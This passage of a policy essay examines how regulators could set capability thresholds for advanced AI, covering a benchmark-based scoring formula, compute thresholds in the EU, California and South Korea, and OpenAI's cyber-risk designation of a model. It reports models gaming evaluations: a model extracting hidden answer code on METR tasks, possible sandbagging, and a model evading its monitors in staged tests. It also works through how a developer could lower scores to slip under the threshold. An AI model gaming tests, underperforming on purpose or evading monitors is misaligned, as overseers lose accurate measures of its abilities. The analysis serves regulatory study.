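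They wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, which released it in October 2025 with five others by outside experts. It gives their opinions and doesn't bind the Commission. Hobbhahn later joined the scientific panel. The study compares models with each other and doesn't try to define AGI, but a board that wanted to define AGI by test scores would also have to produce a set of tests, a way to combine them, a pass mark and a procedure for replacing all three.

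### From four tests to one score

The formula comes from principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method for summarising many measurements in a few numbers. Suppose a school has every pupil's marks in four subjects. Pupils who do well in one subject tend to do well in the others, so a single number can capture much of the difference between pupils. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the four marks on which the pupils differ most. The second component captures as much as possible of the remaining differences, for example that some pupils are better at maths than at languages.

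Language models' results show much the same pattern as the pupils'. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found that a few components could summarise models' results on a broad set of benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that these components also predicted results on harder tasks outside the original set, more accurately than training compute or model size did.

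Hobbhahn and colleagues ran 33 models on four tests:

- MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. It is a harder version of MMLU, the benchmark in one of the Metaculus questions, with ten possible answers instead of four.
- GPQA-diamond has science questions that can take a human expert more than 30 minutes.
- MATH-level-5 is the hardest of five levels in a collection of competition mathematics problems.
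- HumanEval asks the model to write short computer programs and then runs them to see whether they work.

The authors subtracted the average score on each test and divided by the spread, so that a test with widely scattered scores wouldn't dominate the result. They then used PCA to find the first component, which simplifies to:

Score = 2.60 × M + 3.27 × G + 2.30 × L + 1.98 × H − 5.25

Here M is the model's result on MMLU-Pro, G on GPQA-diamond, L on MATH-level-5 and H on HumanEval, each written as a fraction (73% is 0.73). Subtracting 5.25 gives the average of the 33 models a score of zero, and full marks on every test would give 4.90. GPQA-diamond has the largest multiplier because the models' scores were closest together on it, which makes a one-point lead there more unusual, and not because the authors think science matters most. Once the tests are on a common scale, each counts for roughly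 a quarter of the total.

The first component accounts for 69% of the variation among the 33 models, so the formula leaves out nearly a third of it. Two models with the same score could have quite different strengths. The authors interpret the component as "general capabilities", but acknowledge that nobody has fully shown what it means. PCA only finds what varies most between models, which may not be intelligence or have anything to do with danger.

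The study also includes a simpler version in which the regulator averages the four results. On the study's data, the average puts the same nine models at or above GPT-4o, the reference model in the example. Since PCA makes little difference here, the average is probably the better choice for a law, because a company could check it with a calculator and a judge could understand it without an expert witness.

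### Choosing the reference model

The example sets the threshold at 0.99, the score of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Hobbhahn and colleagues say they chose that model arbitrarily and that by July 2025 OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic. All three models are now far behind the leaders.

The choice of reference model matters more than anything in the formula. With the same tests, weights and data, nine of the 33 models qualify if the reference is GPT-4o, but only two qualify if it is o1-preview, an early version of o1 that scores 2.79. The nine come from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, and the two are both from OpenAI.

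The study leaves this choice to the enforcement authority, which should base it on legal, policy and risk considerations. This division is sensible because experts can determine which models perform alike and how large the errors are, but have no special authority to decide how many companies should carry a legal burden. The study also doesn't claim that the method suits the final legal classification, which it treats as outside its scope.

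Small differences near the threshold could cause large disputes. Mistral Large, made by the French company Mistral, ranks just below GPT-4o with a score of 0.94. It would have passed the threshold with four more correct answers on GPQA-diamond, which has 198 questions. The published formula rounds its weights to two decimal places, which gives GPT-4o a score of about 0.98 and puts it below the threshold based on its own results. A regulator would have to publish the exact weights and a margin of error.

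### Screening out weaker models

Running every test on every model would waste money, so the study proposes three steps:

1. Run MMLU-Pro. A model that scores below 65% isn't assumed to have high-impact capabilities, and testing stops.
2. Run GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, where the minimums are 40% and 45%.
3. Run the remaining tests and calculate the overall score.

The percentages are only illustrative. The study also specifies how to run the tests, because the set-up can change a result, as the two harnesses did for Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The model should reason step by step without seeing worked examples. The tester runs MMLU-Pro once and averages three runs of each other benchmark.

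Screening saves effort, but it could miss a strong model. The best model in the study, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 79% on MMLU-Pro and 3.11 overall. If it had scored 64% on MMLU-Pro with its other scores unchanged, its overall score would still have been about 2.7, far above the threshold, but nobody would have calculated it. Requiring a minimum on each ability makes sense when a high score is used to claim general intelligence, but it gives companies an easy way to avoid legal duties when a high score triggers them.

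### How a slightly lower score avoids the duties

Suppose a developer's new model would score 73%, 50%, 55% and 90% at full capability. The table compares those results with the results if the model scored five percentage points lower on every test.

| Test | Weight | Best effort | Adds | Five points lower | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.73 | 1.90 | 0.68 | 1.77 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 0.50 | 1.64 | 0.45 | 1.47 |
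| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 | 0.55 | 1.27 | 0.50 | 1.15 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.90 | 1.78 | 0.85 | 1.68 |
| Total after subtracting 5.25 | | | 1.33 | | 0.82 |

At its best, the model scores above GPT-4o's 0.99. If it scores five points lower on every test, it falls below the line but still passes the screening and looks like an ordinary, fairly good model. The four weights add up to 10.15, so each point lost on every test lowers the score by about 0.10. The model's best score is 0.34 above the line, so the developer only needs to lower each test result by about 3.4 points.

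A developer that did this on purpose would be sandbagging. It could train the model to do worse on the tests, or test an unaltered model badly, for example by not giving it enough room to finish its reasoning. The study's data include an accidental case of bad testing. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models available in early 2025, came 31st out of 33 because it kept running out of space before it submitted an answer. It scored 7% on GPQA-diamond, where guessing would get about 25%. The error was recognizable because R1 was already famous. A regulator would not have that clue if the model were unfamiliar and its score believable.

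Hobbhahn and colleagues propose several countermeasures. They expect companies to avoid low scores because customers would think the model was poor. That concern would deter a large drop in the score, but customers would hardly notice a drop of 3.4 points, and a company could advertise its results on newer tests instead.

The study also proposes banning developers from training on the test questions to raise or lower their scores. Regulators would rely on statistical analysis and whistleblowers to catch offenders. Statistical analysis might reveal a model that does much worse on the official questions than on similar new ones. A small, even shortfall across all subjects would be harder to spot, so a whistleblower might be more useful there.

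The strongest countermeasure is for the regulator to repeat the tests. If it gets a "substantially better" result using the company's reported methods, the regulator's result counts. This would catch a company that tested its model badly, provided the regulator had access to the model and treated a difference of a few points as substantial. The study doesn't specify how large the difference has to be.

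Repeating the test wouldn't help if the model itself was deliberately underperforming, because it could do so for the regulator too. The study covers only sandbagging by developers. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi noted that results on some biology tests had slipped slightly and worried that the model might be sandbagging. Scores also vary for other reasons, and a regulator that saw only the scores couldn't tell whether sandbagging had lowered them.

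### The robustness tests

Hobbhahn and colleagues checked whether small changes to the data would change the ranking of the 33 models. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. When they added random errors, typically of about five points, to every result, tau was 0.91, meaning that 23 of the 528 pairs of models swapped places. Tau also stayed above 0.9 when they removed any one of the four tests. With only two tests, it fell to between 0.80 and 0.88.

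The authors conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes, although they call the analysis preliminary and say it has known problems. The results are good evidence that the formula can sort models into a rough order, but much weaker evidence that it can decide a close case. The law depends on which side of the threshold a model is on, so swaps near the threshold matter far more than swaps at the bottom. Random errors of 2.5 points on each test, the smallest the authors tried, would typically move a score by about 0.13, more than twice the 0.05 gap between GPT-4o and Mistral Large.

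The checks also don't cover sandbagging. Random errors partly cancel out in the total because they raise some results and lower others, but a sandbagging model loses points on every test.

Some of the data look wrong, too. The table lists Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, at 73.3% on the hardest mathematics problems, slightly above o1-preview. It could not have matched o1-preview at mathematics. The score may be one of the few missing results that the authors estimated from the rest of the data. They describe the table as a demonstration and say that a real version would have to be far more rigorous.

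### When a test stops working

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score too close to the maximum to be distinguished. The study applies this label when the three most capable models are all within one point of the maximum. The regulator should then replace the benchmark.

This rule would often take effect too late. The authors thought HumanEval might already have stopped separating the leading models by May 2025, but the top three models in their table scored 97%, 95% and 94% on it, which isn't close enough for the rule to apply. FrontierMath Tier 4 has the same problem. OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" it with 98%, but the private version has only 41 problems, so one wrong answer lowers a score by 2.4 points, and the study's rule wouldn't apply until three models had solved every problem.

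Flawed questions delay the rule further, because they can put the maximum score out of reach. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems that Hobbhahn and colleagues wanted to add to their formula. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models often failed, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Many of the automatic checks rejected correct solutions, in one case because the solution didn't use a function name that the problem never mentioned.

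If no model could solve those 82 problems, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best reported score had already reached 80.9%, which left room for about 3 more points rather than the apparent 19. Under the study's method, a regulator can lower the assumed maximum in such cases, but only after someone has found the faults.

Some models had also been trained on the answers. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original solution or exact wording of at least some problems. The problems came from public code that many companies use for training, so the models could have learned them without any intent to cheat. The study's selection criteria make this more likely because they favour well-known tests with questions that anyone can download. Hidden questions are harder to leak, but a company can't use them to check its own model and challenge the result,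 so it has to trust the regulator. The study suggests that the regulator could keep some hidden questions as a check, which would be a reasonable compromise.

A replacement benchmark can have the same faults. OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and the top score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the test's tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. By that estimate only about 70% of the tasks were sound, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some broken ones. Some checks accepted incomplete work.

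Experts make mistakes even when they write questions specifically for a benchmark. Professional mathematicians wrote and checked FrontierMath's problems, but in June 2026 Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, corrected or removed 42% of them, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. It had used AI to help find the errors. OpenAI also reports that AI now makes such reviews much easier, so a board could check its tests more thoroughly than was practical a few years ago.

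The formula is partly protected against faulty questions because it compares each model with a reference model that answered the same ones. If 5% of the questions are impossible, both models lose about the same number of points. Leaked answers are a bigger problem because a new model may have seen them in training when the older reference model hadn't. The new model would then look more capable than it is.

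A regulator would also need a rule for verdicts based on a test later found to be flawed. If a company had spent a year meeting extra duties because of faulty questions, it would want the decision reversed. The study explains how to replace a test but not how to correct past results.

### One model with three scores

Even a sound test needs a rule for handling cheating. In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that it is expected to complete in half of its attempts. Sol often cheated, in one task by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer.

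METR (2026) got three very different results from the same test runs:

| How METR scored the cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

If a law had required a licence at 24 hours, whether Sol needed one would have depended on the scoring rule. There are arguments for each rule. Counting a stolen answer as a failure seems fair, because the model hasn't shown that it can do the task. But the model might have been able to do the task honestly, in which case counting a failure understates its ability. A regulator worried about hacking might also be more concerned by a model that can break into the test than by one that can pass it.

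METR considers none of the three figures reliable. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and other results OpenAI had shared, that Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models. A formula can't weigh other evidence when one of its inputs fails, which is an argument for having experts interpret the scores. However, METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

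The four tests in the formula give a model little opportunity to cheat, because they mostly require a single answer. The authors also want to include tests such as SWE-bench Verified, in which the model uses software tools. Those tests reveal more about what current models can do, but they would introduce the scoring problem that METR faced.

### Is a six-monthly update fast enough?

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the tests, the threshold and the testing instructions every six months. A group of experts from several disciplines could oversee the selection of tests and create new ones where necessary. This group would do part of the proposed AGI board's job, but the authority would have the final say on whether a test meets the criteria and would choose the reference model.

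The authors based the six-month interval on the pace of progress in 2025, and progress may since have sped up. When METR investigated Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026, it found that benchmark scores for the company's models had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. At that rate, the experts would have to update the method about every three months to keep the progress between updates at the level the authors had in mind. This is a rough estimate, since the figure covers one company and uses its own index.

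Recent tests have become outdated quickly. FrontierMath Tier 4 came out in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of it, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI. Astra had nearly completed it 14 months later. ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and its successor a year later. A board that met every six months would have had at least one chance to replace each test in time, so these two cases don't show that six months is too long between meetings.

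In a newer and more worrying case, the UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network as its hardest hacking test, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6 Astra, released about ten weeks after METR's report on Sol, solved every run it finished. A board that started work on a test just after one update could find it useless by the next.

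Measuring a model also takes time. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a typical evaluation takes one to two weeks or more, and that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it had in May 2026. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that to estimate a model's limit, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest tasks, so METR's estimate of 12 hours had a range of 5 to 66 hours.

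EU procedure could slow updates further. If the Commission put the formula into law through a delegated act, each change would normally wait out the three-month objection period, half of every six-month cycle. The Commission could avoid the delay by fixing only the method in law and letting officials update the tests, but then politicians would have less control over who has to comply.

How often the tests need replacing depends on whether the threshold is fixed or rises with the best models. If the regulator kept GPT-4o as a permanent minimum, the old tests would remain useful for years, because they could still separate models below that level from models above it. But the Act's definition requires the threshold to keep up with the best models, so the regulator needs tests that separate them from those just behind, and those tests saturate first.

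The regulator could keep spare tests ready and replace a test as soon as the leading models approach the maximum score or auditors find serious faults, instead of waiting for a fixed date. It could set a new threshold even faster by running the existing tests on a newer reference model. Companies would find these changes somewhat harder to predict, so the regulator might announce the conditions for a change in advance and give companies a short period to adjust.

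Better tests could also last longer. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, presents 68 mathematical problems that nobody had solved by August 2026. A model has to submit a proof that a computer can check, so there is no answer to leak and little room for marking errors. Astra scored 3%. According to Epoch AI, mathematicians or AI systems had solved 17 of the problems by late October, so even this test may not last long. It would also be a poor basis for the EU's threshold, because a test that nearly every model fails can't separate the leaders from the rest.

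METR has taken another approach and added longer, more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one task, models had to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Tasks like this may take longer to saturate, and are closer to the work people do. But they need human judges, and other judges might give different marks, so a company that narrowly crossed the line would have a better case for an appeal than it would with a multiple-choice test.

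## What laws and companies use instead: training compute and specific dangers

Some laws and companies use thresholds that don't require a definition of AGI. The EU, California and South Korea all set thresholds for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This lets lawmakers avoid much of the trouble with benchmarks, because they don't have to test what a model can do. Some leading developers have set thresholds for particular dangers, such as the ability to break into well-protected computers.

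### Three laws and a model between their thresholds

Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

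South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, also uses a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* lists it alongside two other criteria, the use of state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad effect on fundamental rights. Chambers' *Korea releases draft enforcement decree of the AI Framework Act* reports that a draft of the act's enforcement decree covered only systems that met both the compute threshold and further criteria published by the government. South Korea is holding off on most investigations and fines for at least the first year.

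| | EU | California | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Other conditions | None, but the developer can argue that its model is an exception | Revenue above $500 million a year for the main duties | Advanced technology and a broad effect on rights |
| Main duties | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework, report risk assessments and incidents | Identify, assess and reduce risks |
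| Who can change the threshold | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The state legislature | The government, by decree |

The training compute of Meta's Llama 3 405B falls between the two figures. A common rule of thumb estimates a language model's training compute as six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of a word) of training data. The model has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the total is about 3.8 × 10^25 operations (6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion). Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports that Austria's regulator reached the same figure.

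That is nearly four times the EU threshold but only 38% of the Californian and Korean ones. In the EU, Meta would have to meet the heavier duties or argue that Llama is an exception. California's law doesn't count Llama as a frontier model, and Korea's safety duties don't apply to it. The thresholds differ because California's legislature wanted to cover only the most advanced models and spare smaller companies, while the EU chose a figure that covers more models. The difference doesn't come from a disagreement about what Llama can do.

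### Why lawmakers count compute

A developer has to plan its training run and pay for the chips, so it knows roughly how much compute a model will take before the model exists. SB 53 can therefore cover companies that have started to train a frontier model and intend to use enough compute to cross the threshold. A board that tested for AGI would have to wait until there was a model to test.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) gives several reasons why compute became a reasonable stand-in for ability. A model's error on its training task falls predictably as compute increases. Compute is also easy to quantify and detect, and only a few companies make the chips. Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests, doesn't affect the count, because a developer can understate the compute used in training only by falsifying its records.

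The best argument for using compute is that it is a simple way to filter models. No regulator can examine every chatbot closely, and a compute threshold picks out a small group for closer examination without anyone running a benchmark. The preamble to the EU AI Act describes compute as only one of the relevant approximations for a model's capabilities and calls for benchmarks to supplement it. If the threshold catches a harmless model, its developer can contest the classification. A wrong decision about whether a model is AGI would be harder to undo if a licence or a ban depended on it.

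Outsiders can't easily check a model's training compute because developers of proprietary models rarely publish exact figures. When South Korea was drafting its decree, Asia Business Daily reported that no model anywhere met the 10^26 standard, yet Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 3 was above it. A regulator with access to a company's records could check the figure, but the public would have to trust the regulator.

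### Why the right number keeps changing

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, developers could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using only 10^25 after about two years. At the fastest rate, they could do so after about seven months. These estimates are too far apart for lawmakers to use them to set a fixed schedule for lowering a compute threshold.

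The paper concludes that compute thresholds need to fall as training becomes more efficient. Eventually even lower thresholds might not help, because if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model, regulators would have no practical way of finding everyone who did it.

Yet much of the pressure in Europe has been to raise the threshold. France and Germany pushed for a higher figure to ease the burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Developers are also using more compute for training, so a fixed threshold covers more models each year. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months.

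Both sides can be right because they want the threshold to do different things. A threshold meant to pick out the most advanced models has to rise as the leading companies' training runs grow, while one meant to catch every model that could help someone build a weapon has to fall as developers need less compute to reach the same capability. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, which favours a higher threshold.

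The European Commission has been slow to decide whether to change the compute threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. As of April, the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, and Article 51 still had its original wording in November.

Models can also use compute after training, by reasoning for longer before they answer or by making many attempts and keeping the best one. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of how regulators might govern this use of compute, found that existing laws with compute thresholds attach no duties to it. The paper suggests that an ability which takes 10^26 operations to train into a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 training operations in a model that reasons longer or tries repeatedly. The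 second model would be well below all three legal thresholds.

Those figures are only illustrative, but Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show the effect is real. On the Standard harness, its score roughly tripled between the "low" and "high" reasoning settings, with no extra training.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes a measure that combines both kinds of compute:

Score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

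Inference means running a trained model, and a and b are weights that someone would have to choose. If the two weights are equal, a model trained with 10^24 operations that uses 100 times as much compute on each answer gets the same score as one trained with 10^26. The paper calls the measure imperfect. The measure would also lose the main advantage of a compute threshold, because customers can decide after release how long a model runs. A regulator would have to specify a standard setting, much as ARC Prize has to specify a harness.

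Developers can also save compute by starting from an existing model. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Another technique, distillation, trains a small model on a large one's answers. The EU's compute count includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, and California's includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run.

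It is still unclear whether California's act makes a company that fine-tunes someone else's model count the compute used to train the original. Lawfare notes that Airbnb uses the Chinese model Qwen extensively and might technically become a frontier developer if it fine-tuned Qwen for customer service. If the original compute doesn't count, a software company could offer a fine-tuned model nearly as capable as the best available and avoid the act. Lawfare suggests counting both the original and the fine-tuning compute but narrowing which companies qualify as frontier developers.

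### California's yearly review

California's legislature expected its definitions to go out of date. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update three of them: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department invited public comments until 1 June 2026 through its web page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The yearly duty has no end date, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

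The act also lists criteria for a good definition. Companies should be able to tell as early as possible, ideally before training, whether the law will cover them. This should be simple to determine, and people outside the company should be able to verify it. The department must consider comparable thresholds in federal law and international standards, and comments from academics, companies, open-source developers and government.

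These criteria would be useful for judging a proposed definition of AGI, and most existing definitions would do badly on them. A developer can't know before training whether its model will match a well-educated adult, and independent testers might disagree even afterwards. Training compute is a simple measure that gives early warning, but it is harder for outsiders to verify.

An earlier version of the bill would have let the state's Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. According to a California Assembly analysis, an amendment replaced this power with the yearly report, so the department can only recommend changes, which the legislature has to pass. SB 53 was introduced in January 2025 and took almost nine months to become law. If a bill based on the first report took as long, it would become law in late September 2027, by which time training could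 be several times more efficient.

The Commission could act faster because it can change its threshold without new legislation. But the AI Act requires it to act only "when necessary" and sets no deadline, and the threshold has stayed the same. California's method takes longer to fix a problem, but it requires an official to look for problems by a set date. A board could have both the power to revise its tests and a duty to report each year on whether they still work.

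The act instructs the department to keep the definition of a frontier model aimed at models "at the frontier", so the threshold should normally rise as the field advances. The yearly review isn't designed to bring in models from smaller companies or models behind the frontier. The legislature acknowledges in the act that such models may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that it may then need to pass another law.

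### Few governments use a threshold at all

Most governments haven't followed the EU in setting a number. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined laws, guidance, strategies and proposals in places that don't host a leading AI developer. Their sample includes the EU, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya but not the United States or China. Among 101 relevant documents, they found 52 definitions of general-purpose AI or a recognised type of it, such as generative AI, but 58% of the documents contained none.

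Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions had at least one definition. Fifteen of those cover a system if it fits a written description or produces a certain kind of content, such as images. Only the EU and South Korea let an authority designate a particular system, and only they use what the survey calls a capability trigger. That term is a little misleading because it includes thresholds for training compute or the number of parameters. Just over two-thirds of the definitions don't mention the ability to do a variety of tasks, which is what makes AI general.

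Of the 20 binding laws that Schwab and colleagues found, 15 impose duties without defining general-purpose AI, whereas nearly half of the non-binding documents define it. They consider this a weakness because precision is missing where it has legal effect. But a law doesn't always need to define the technology. For example, a ban on using AI to make sexual images of children can apply to any system that produces them, without anyone having to establish how general the system is.

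Banning particular uses of AI works for harms a legislature can describe in advance, but only once somebody has misused a system. The survey by Schwab and colleagues found that prohibitions were nearly four times as likely to target what people do with AI as what a system can do, so enforcement usually has to wait for harm. The survey's counts are a less reliable guide to the rest of the world, because Schwab and colleagues chose the sample deliberately, based their categories partly on the AI Act, and published the survey as a working paper. It does show that governments can regulate AI extensively without agreeing on what general-purpose AI is, let alone AGI.

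### OpenAI's threshold for dangerous hacking

SB 53 applies to companies based on training compute and requires them to watch for a short list of dangers. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

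Each large developer, rather than the state, sets the test for these. It has to publish its thresholds for dangerous abilities, explain what it will do when a model reaches one, and follow its own framework. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review.

OpenAI had used thresholds of this kind since 2023 under its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy on dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on many well-protected, important systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol at "High", the level below.

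On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to tests from the previous few days and the opinions of experts. Without waiting for certainty, the company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

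By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently published flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During that test Astra found and used two unreported flaws. In work led by experts, it also broke out of a browser's protections to run commands on the computer, and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

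The designation affected how people could use the model. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and at first limited the advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. OpenAI released the model broadly two days after the designation.

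Brockman and Huang's claims about AGI that same week had no known legal consequence and didn't change who could use Astra or what OpenAI had to do to protect it. The cyber designation described a danger that the framework already linked to stronger safeguards, so people could act on it without agreeing on whether the model was intelligent.

A specific threshold still requires judgement. The framework doesn't define "many" systems or specify how well protected they must be, and the examples OpenAI published involve only a few pieces of software. Another company could have chosen High based on the same results. The benchmark couldn't settle the question because Astra had already reached the maximum score, so OpenAI relied on experts, as a board would.

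Testing for a particular danger doesn't prevent sandbagging either, where a model deliberately underperforms on an evaluation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could do this without being detected. The company had seen little sign of such behaviour outside these staged tests, but a regulator would have to consider the possibility.

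OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests, declared the result and decided that its safeguards were good enough for release. It delayed a valuable product to do this, which is some evidence that a company can take its own rules seriously. But nobody outside OpenAI made the final decision, and a company under more pressure might have decided differently. SB 53 doesn't prevent a developer from relaxing its thresholds later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. An expert board with a narrower job could write those thresholds or check developers' conclusions without defining AGI.

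### Is AGI the wrong trigger?

OpenAI's Astra shows that a model can become dangerous before it becomes general. It can break into well-protected computers, but it probably fails the ten-ability definition of AGI because it lacks a lasting memory, which hacking hardly requires. If a law had imposed security duties only on systems that met that definition, OpenAI would have owed none for Astra. Lowering the pass mark would make the duties apply earlier, but the score would still mix abilities that matter for hacking with others that don't.

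Another objection, made by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), is that no threshold of AI ability leads to sudden effects on the world. Businesses have to build products around a new model, reorganise work and deal with the model's failures, which can take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what an AI can do from the power people give it. On this view, a declaration of AGI gives a policymaker very little guidance on what to do next, and a regulator would do better to watch where people put AI in charge of something important.

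Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue in *Stop treating "AGI" as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) that the term creates an illusion of agreement and hides choices about values. They want researchers to pursue more specific goals chosen by a wider range of people. Their paper is about research goals, but a statute that used "AGI" would have a similar problem, since legislators could all vote for the word while expecting it to cover different systems.

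These arguments are strong against making AGI the only trigger but weaker against having any trigger for general ability, because a list of dangers contains only those its writers thought of. The AI Act's preamble acknowledges that people may understand a model's full range of abilities only after its release. For example, a model might find a new way to manipulate a market and cause enormous losses without matching anything on a developer's list.

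Some dangers also come from the breadth of a model's abilities. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* suggests that the hacking skill of Anthropic's Mythos came from its broader abilities, since a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find flaws in it. If so, growing general ability is a reason to look for dangers that nobody has tested for. It doesn't identify those dangers, but regulators could use it to decide when to review the list.

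Mass job replacement is the clearest example of a harm that a list like California's would miss. Suppose an AI system took over a third of office jobs within five years. It might do this without injuring anyone, attacking a computer or escaping human control, and there would be no single incident to report. The harm would come from the system's ability to do many ordinary tasks cheaply, which is close to what an economic definition of AGI measures.

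A government could still respond to job losses without a finding of AGI. Sarma and colleagues recommend that workforce policy follow observed effects, such as displacement and changes in productivity, while safety measures follow what AI can do. Workforce policy then wouldn't change because of a system that could in theory replace millions of workers but that hardly any employer uses. But help may arrive late, because a country can't set up retraining or new income support in the month when unemployment starts to rise.

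Sarma and colleagues also suggest more concrete signs that governments should rethink their plans, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. Both would indicate broad and growing ability without requiring anyone to judge whether a system is AGI, though someone would still have to decide what counts as half of AI research. These signs are meant to prompt a review rather than impose duties, so a mistake would do much less harm.

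## A proposed US standards body that would set the line

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body would decide which AI models count as the most advanced and test them before release. Like the proposed AGI board, it would write a definition and check models against it, but the definition would be of the most advanced models rather than AGI.

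### Benchmarks first, a required pass later

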